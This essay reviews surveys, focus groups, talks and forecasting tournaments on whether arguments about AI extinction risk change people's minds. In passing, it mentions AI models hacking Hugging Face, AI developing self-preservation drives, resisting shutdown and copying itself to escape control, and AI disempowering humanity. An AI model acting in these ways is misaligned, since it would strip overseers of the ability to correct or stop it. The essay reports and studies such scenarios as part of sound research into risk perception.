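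People can also support action without accepting the argument. In late July and August 2026 the market-research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in the first round supported six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is common, a petition would be weak evidence of how many of its signatories believe that AI could cause extinction.

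The same tests came close to comparing a credibility cue with evidence. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models, which most participants hadn't heard about. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had seemed like fearmongering now seemed real.

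This suggests that describing an event can work where citing a list of worried executives fails, at least with people who distrust the executives. But Engagious gives no figures for the change and also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The story may also have worked because it was vivid. Participants named *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response, which doesn't show whether they had thought about what the incident implies for systems more capable than today's.

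Events since 2025 have weakened the case that talk of extinction can't reach the public. Trippenbach and colleagues based that case partly on internet searches for "AI extinction", which had stayed very low despite years of warnings. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey had 300 people, so the last increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

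News, rather than a better explanation, seems to have finally drawn attention to the argument. Soares had made it for years, and in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, he told a reporter that the message "never broke containment until now". Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* also quotes the director of a documentary on AI risk, which came out in March and had less impact than he expected. In the week Coxon resigned, the director was getting more calls than before from friends and family who wanted his view of the risks. Two parents approached a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on.

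### An hour at Harvard

A longer presentation gives people more of an argument to weigh. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

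Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Thorstad makes a similar point.

Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised their estimates. People chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

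About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match answers from both surveys for 89 of them. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. The median person moved up only one range, but the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so a few people crossing a boundary were enough to shift it.

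After the event, people also said how much they had heard or read about such arguments before that day. One person had heard nothing, and raised their estimate. These are the results for everyone else, with the percentages converted into numbers of people:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised | Same | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
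| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The movement upwards was not random. Kestin and Soares show this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. One is that each person who changed their answer was equally likely to go up or down. The other uses the proportions that actually occurred, 29 up and 6 down out of 35:

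likelihood ratio = (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

So the data are about 3,700 times more likely under the second explanation. The figure slightly overstates the support for that explanation, because Kestin and Soares chose its proportions after seeing the results. It also shows only that something pushed people upwards, not what did. The same formula gives a ratio of 4 for the experts' fall, which two coin tosses would also give if they landed the same way.

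None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. If familiarity made no difference, the chance of this among ten people picked at random from the audience would be only about 1.5%. But the experts don't clearly differ from the people who had heard "a great deal". If experts were as likely to raise their estimate as that group, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

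Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. A simpler explanation is that the experts had heard Soares's case before. Someone who has already weighed an argument has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again, though the estimate of someone who never changes their mind would also stay the same.

The larger shifts among newcomers are just as ambiguous. Newcomers heard more that was new to them, so they had more reason to update. But the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who know little about a subject will rely more on cues, and newcomers were listening to a confident author. Their confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of real belief updating,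 but an impressive speaker could produce the same pattern.

Familiarity was unrelated to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards people who reported more familiarity tended to give lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found the opposite among AI experts, with those who knew least about AI safety also the least concerned. The Harvard pattern may be partly due to people being asked about their familiarity at the end. They may have judged how much they knew before by how much the arguments surprised them, answering "a little" if they had just heard several surprising ones and "a great deal" if they had heard none. That alone would make the least familiar group look the most persuadable.

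### What else could have moved the audience

Everyone at the Harvard talk got the argument, the speaker, the setting and the survey together, and there was no control group, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The audience also had reasons to trust Soares apart from his argument. He runs a research institute, had a book out on the subject and was speaking at an event that Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted. People could also see and hear how the rest of the room reacted.

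Some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to see. The survey's anonymity should have reduced this pressure, but people can want to please a speaker even if he will never know who they are. Others may have raised their answers because they wanted to feel that their evening had been worthwhile.

The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters in 2023 and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People like this may be unusually open to the argument, but their agreement may also rise less because it starts so high.

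Another 40 people answered the first survey but had no matching answer to the second. Some may have left because the event didn't impress them. If none of the 40 changed their estimate, the average rise for all 129 people who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Soares gave the talk, Kestin moderated, and the two of them wrote the study. Soares has an obvious interest in showing that his talks work, and he and Kestin chose the questions and the analysis. They disclose most of these problems, and anyone can check their arithmetic against the published counts. But the counts don't show what would have happened with a different speaker or topic.

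An hour's talk didn't clearly raise estimates more than a short article or video. The Observatory's news items raised the average estimate by 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, slightly more than the Harvard event did. That multiplied the odds by about 1.6. The Harvard newcomers, who most resemble the Observatory's participants, gained 12 points. If they started near the audience's average of 50%, their odds also rose by a factor of about 1.6. This match is worth checking, but it may be a coincidence, since there were only 15 newcomers and neither study had a control group.

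A longer argument could still have advantages that these surveys missed. In the AI Impacts poll, printed counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates, but the Harvard audience heard objections along with Soares's answers to them, and its estimates rose. An hour's talk might also have a more lasting effect than a clip, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict, but neither the Observatory nor Kestin and Soares surveyed people again weeks later.

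### A talk with the argument taken out

To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers would need to remove the reasons and keep everything else about the event the same. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment that did this for conspiracy theories. People discussed a theory they believed with an AI that tried to talk them out of it, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI was much less persuasive when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief, which cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, made no credible difference.

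A similar test for existential risk could use three videos with the same speaker, introduction and length, and assign people to them at random:

1. The speaker gives the full case, with premises, evidence and replies to objections.
2. The speaker states the same conclusion just as confidently, but spends the time on his career, his fears and the policies he wants, and gives no reasons to accept the premises.
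3. The speaker talks about an unrelated subject.

The difference between the first two groups would measure how much the reasons add. The difference between the last two would measure the combined effect of the speaker's authority, the bare conclusion and the wish to give the expected answer. Any change in the third group would come from answering the same question twice. The speaker should give no probability in any version.

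Researchers with no stake in the result should run the study, ask people how familiar they are with the subject before showing them the video, and have them type their estimates. A month later, the researchers could ask for the estimate again in a survey that appears to be about several risks, so that people would be less likely to guess which answer is wanted. They could also offer a real petition and count the signatures, which would measure action separately from belief.

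The Harvard results imply that individual changes have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the study would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups. Testing the effect of the setting would be harder. The researchers could show the same video to some people alone and to others in a hall, but people in the same hall influence each other, so the study would need many separate screenings.

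Even this design couldn't completely separate the speaker from the argument. In the 1981 experiment, strong arguments also made the speaker seem better qualified. Viewers of the full case would probably trust the speaker more than viewers of the version without reasons, and some might raise their estimates because of that trust. The researchers would count this as an effect of the argument, so they should also ask viewers how competent the speaker seemed.

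## What AI researchers know about the arguments

AI researchers have technical knowledge that most of the public lacks, so the elaboration likelihood model predicts that they will rely less on cues and more on the argument. But someone can be skilled at building AI systems without having read the argument that such systems might seek power. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas about the risk and what they believed about it. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with its premises.

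### Who took part in Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. The survey used "expert" broadly, since a year of professional work or a graduate course in machine learning was enough to qualify. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

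The safety researchers' nine average scores are all multiples of 1/7 (1.57, for example, is 11/7), so the group almost certainly had only seven people.

### Knowing the term and knowing the idea

Field listed four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and participants rated their knowledge of each on a five-point scale, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts the results section, where 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the idea, and the true figure could be much higher, because the 63% includes people who recognised the name.

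Even with that correction, most of these experts knew little about a central premise of the argument. Their familiarity with other safety terms varied. Only 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that last proposal, so a researcher could assess the argument without knowing about the proposal.

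People can also know an idea without knowing its usual name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who train models do something like this every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, but far fewer knew that term well.

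### Nine statements and two outlooks

To find out what the experts believed, Field had a language model extract objections from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the answers before anyone read the texts that Field later assigned:

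| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
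| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Some of these answers have probably changed. Few participants thought that existing methods could produce AGI, but they answered before the advances in mathematics that Christiano described in his lecture.

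Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that humans could always switch it off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" outlook. People with the opposite outlook, "uncontrollable agent", expected AI to have self-preservation drives and were concerned about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" group also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

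However, the correlations don't show that experts fall into two camps. Field drew a link between two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of people also held views from both outlooks, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

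### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field's main evidence is that people more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation is only −0.23, which squares to about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for around 5% of the variation in that belief. Field nonetheless describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong.

The seven safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation by themselves. They scored about 1.8 points lower than everyone else on the statement that risks are overstated. Suppose that they averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 while everyone else averaged 1.2, and that the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.3. If they made up 8% of the sample, the gap between the two groups would create this correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts:

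0.08 × 0.92 × (2.3 × −1.8) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.20

The familiarity figures are assumptions, because Field doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers. A second result holds up a little better. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. These percentages fit 4 people out of 26 and 35 out of 85. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on this statement, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, removing them would leave 4 out of 19, or 21%. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 20, and chance would produce one that large about one time in ten.

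Even a solid correlation between knowing the arguments and being concerned wouldn't show which causes the other. People who find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it, while people who find it silly may stop reading early. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but it would be odd to conclude that astronomers doubt astrology because they haven't studied it enough. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) goes further than Field and attributes the lack of urgency about AI simply to a lack of education. It sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake involved, which assumes that the sceptics are wrong.

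Much larger surveys by AI Impacts are also evidence against a strong effect. According to its *FAQ*, researchers surveyed in 2023 who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Having thought about a subject is different from knowing the arguments, but if ignorance were the main source of doubt, researchers who had thought little about it should have given much lower numbers.

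### Four short readings

The best way to test whether unfamiliarity causes doubt is to give some people the information and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, summarising the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that is mostly about other technologies;
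- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control.

Concern rose slightly afterwards, but all of the changes could have been due to chance. Participants liked Russell's text best. Field interprets the lack of change as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews, but the experiment was probably too small to tell. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If people's answers typically changed by 0.75 points, a comparison of two texts would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which is larger than most short texts produce.

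The written comments show that at least some participants weighed what they read. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that Moore's law, extended far enough, would imply impossibly small transistors. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Neither participant needed to know the term "instrumental convergence" to raise these objections.

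### What researchers say in an hour's conversation

Field based the nine statements on transcripts from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Gates explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that participants responded to a cold email and were paid for a Zoom interview lasting 40 to 60 minutes.

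Gates took people through the argument in stages. They first discussed whether AI could do all the work that humans do. Then Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive with orders to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, stay solvent and limit side effects. Developers find it hard to turn such orders into a mathematical target, so the system could be misaligned. Gates asked whether this was a real danger, and then whether a highly intelligent system would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

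Of the 97 researchers, 55 said at some point that the argument about unintended goals was valid. Those who disagreed gave several reasons:

- developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work;
- testing would catch failures before release;
- designers would choose a better target;
- humans don't share each other's goals perfectly either, and society copes;
- a system can be safe without following its designers' intentions perfectly.

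Researchers made similar objections to the argument about shutdown, adding that people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. In these replies, they address premises, much as Thorstad does. Some replies also depend on trust, because a researcher who expects "the field" or the government to deal with the problem is relying on other people's competence. Seventeen of the 97 said they worried more about people misusing AI.

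Only about 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment before the interview, which allows a rough check on Field's explanation. Of the 55 who accepted the argument after hearing the problem explained, 30 had never heard of alignment. That is about 53% of the 57 researchers who were new to the term, compared with about 63% (25) of the 40 who knew it. In groups this small, a ten-point difference could easily be chance.

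The count is generous because anyone who ever called the argument valid counted as accepting it, even if they also raised objections. One person did most of the coding. The researchers who agreed to talk to a stranger about the future of AI may also have been unusually open-minded or polite.

Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Neither figure shows that people became more worried. Still, the Harvard study had no follow-up of this kind, and these results suggest that an hour of questions and answers can have a more lasting effect than a short text.

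### Which readings researchers prefer

Gates and a colleague later asked 28 researchers to read or watch several introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives this order, from best to worst:

1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts
2. a talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, roughly level
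3. pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell, also roughly level
4. an essay by Ajeya Cotra
5. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk. They gave their lowest rating to one of the most careful versions of the argument, perhaps because it is philosophical and its author does not build AI.

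Status could explain part of this. One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names on the same texts, since a claim that seems deep from a respected colleague may seem speculative from an outsider. But Gates isn't an AI researcher either, and the talk did well. It addressed objections Gates had heard from people much like the audience.

A more basic problem is that the ratings measure whether researchers liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt's series mostly argues that AI systems gain surprising new abilities as they grow, and barely mentions alignment. Another commenter noted that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won, and the music argument nearly did in the AI Impacts poll.

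### Two large surveys that seem to disagree

Surveys of thousands of researchers avoid the problem of tiny groups, but the two largest series have produced opposite headlines. AI Impacts has asked researchers for the probability of catastrophe since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers to name their biggest worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that only 3% named existential risk.

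| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 | 19,874 |
| Responded | 15% | 5% finished | 10% |
| Analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 | 1,580 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Single biggest worry | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Result | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 3.4% named existential risk | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

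(O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the answers that the UCL team analysed.)

The two results are compatible because researchers can name a different worry without dismissing this one, just like the members of the public who put other problems first. Most homeowners insure against fire, though few would call it their biggest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the 3% that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

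The 3% is also a narrow count. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes reading and coding thousands of answers by hand, and lists alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. An answer about AI escaping human control could have gone into any of the three. Together they total at most 8.4%, still below malicious use, which was the most common worry at only 10.6%.

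Scepticism about the danger did not dominate either. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. But they also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public.

### How the wording changes the answer

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability of extinction, as AI Impacts does, treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the related complaint that such questions promote the idea they ask about. AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached the end, and that half of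 them answered questions about everyday harms before seeing any mention of extinction.

This makes it unlikely that a crowd of worried volunteers produced the 5% median, but it doesn't make the number precise. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. One covered extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, another covered only cases where humans can't control AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The general version had a median of 5%, according to Kestin and Soares, who adapted it for their Harvard audience. One of the two narrower versions had a median of 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

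Dates vary even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they said 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

The format of a question can also affect the answers. AI Impacts mentions a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were making the same kind of error, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defence of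 the median, but it is weaker for the many people who may type 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### Newer rounds

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median for the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion changed less than this suggests, as the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them answer 10% or higher. It only just reached 10% here, with 51% of respondents giving at least that figure across the three versions of the question.

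The answers were also nearly two years old when they were published, and predate the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But researchers, like the people in Engagious' focus groups, may support such a policy without expecting a catastrophe.

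### Is a machine-learning researcher an expert on this risk?

There is a good case that AI researchers' expertise helps them judge these arguments. The early steps of Carlsmith's argument concern what AI systems can do, whether they pursue goals and how training shapes those goals. People who train models know how often a system learns something other than what they wanted, and they can tell whether an alarming test result reflects a real tendency or a badly designed test. When one of Gates's interviewees says that designers would simply choose a better target, someone who has tried to write such a target is well placed to judge the claim.

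One reason to doubt that AI researchers have special expertise on these arguments is that few machine-learning researchers study the subjects the later steps depend on. Whether power-seeking systems would defeat human attempts to stop them depends on computer security, military force, company incentives and how quickly governments react. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who says that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". Building models also doesn't give researchers practice at forecasting events decades away, as the 56-year gap between their answers to two similar questions suggests.

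AI Impacts says the forecasts are worth collecting because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and the surveys show that this is false. It doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and the surveys are much weaker evidence for any particular number. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median as the whole field's view and omits the words about disempowerment.

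Specialists in AI risk are another possible source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people add more safeguards. That figure matches AI Impacts' latest median, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

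These specialists know the arguments best, but most people who spend years studying a danger probably thought it serious before they started. The same is true of epidemiologists, whom we trust partly because outbreaks regularly test their claims. Claims about AI risk are tested less often. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one test, in which three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, and the group's median predictions for benchmarks of AI research were mostly right. So the forecasters as a group were worried but did not wildly overestimate short-term progress, though predicting a benchmark score is much easier than predicting whether humanity will lose control.

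It therefore makes sense to give a machine-learning researcher's opinion more weight on how training shapes an AI system's goals than on the overall probability of extinction. A security specialist or a historian of arms races may know more about whether people would manage to stop such a system.

Even within machine learning, researchers' views may depend as much on where they work as on what they know. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen stronger systems, or may have absorbed their colleagues' and employers' beliefs. Outsiders will find it harder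 to tell which if, as 17 of the 25 expected, companies or governments increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. AI Impacts finds survey participants through published papers, and the leading companies are publishing fewer of them, so its large surveys are also likely to miss more of these companies' researchers.

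## Forecasters and worried experts in sustained debate

Surveys usually collect each person's answer once, without debate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has instead paid people who disagree about AI risk to argue with each other for weeks or months. Their estimates barely moved closer together, even when each side could explain the other's arguments. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the other side's case was not the main reason they disagreed.

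### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. They worked in teams on 172 questions, some answerable within two years and others not until 2100.

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because people don't want to wait that long for a prize and couldn't collect one after an extinction. For the long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' judgments. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends it for questions whose answers will come too late to score the forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. According to the Forecasting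 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. Their predictions show that they understood the other participants, but not that they were right about AI.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median estimates:

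| AI causes this by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

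However, the tournament may have involved little debate. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander, suggests that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before.

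The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter argued that experts who stay in such a tournament for months are probably more open to strange ideas than their colleagues. If so, part of the gap between the groups came from which experts participated rather than from what experts know.

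### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of these concerned participants.

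The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

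This is how their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed:

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their average fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited evidence that could have come from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' median to about 210 times.

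The definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap. It required extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over several billion healthy people would not count, although it would be an existential risk under the wider definition that includes disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to see such a takeover as more likely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading.

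A looser definition would narrow the disagreement without removing it. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among the forecasters and 32% among the worried experts.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, people estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

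Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, a measure of how far learning the answer should move a person's estimate on average. The value is low if an event would greatly change the person's view but they are almost sure it won't happen, and zero if the answer wouldn't change their view at all. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's data files, *adversarial collab*, is a forecaster called Eve, who sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question has no value to her.

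Rosenberg and colleagues give a more useful question for an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. These two possibilities have to average out to her current view:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

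If they averaged more, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. The question's value depends on how far she would move her estimate, whichever way it turned out. There is a 35% chance that she would move it by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance that she would move it by 4.3, for an average of 5.6.

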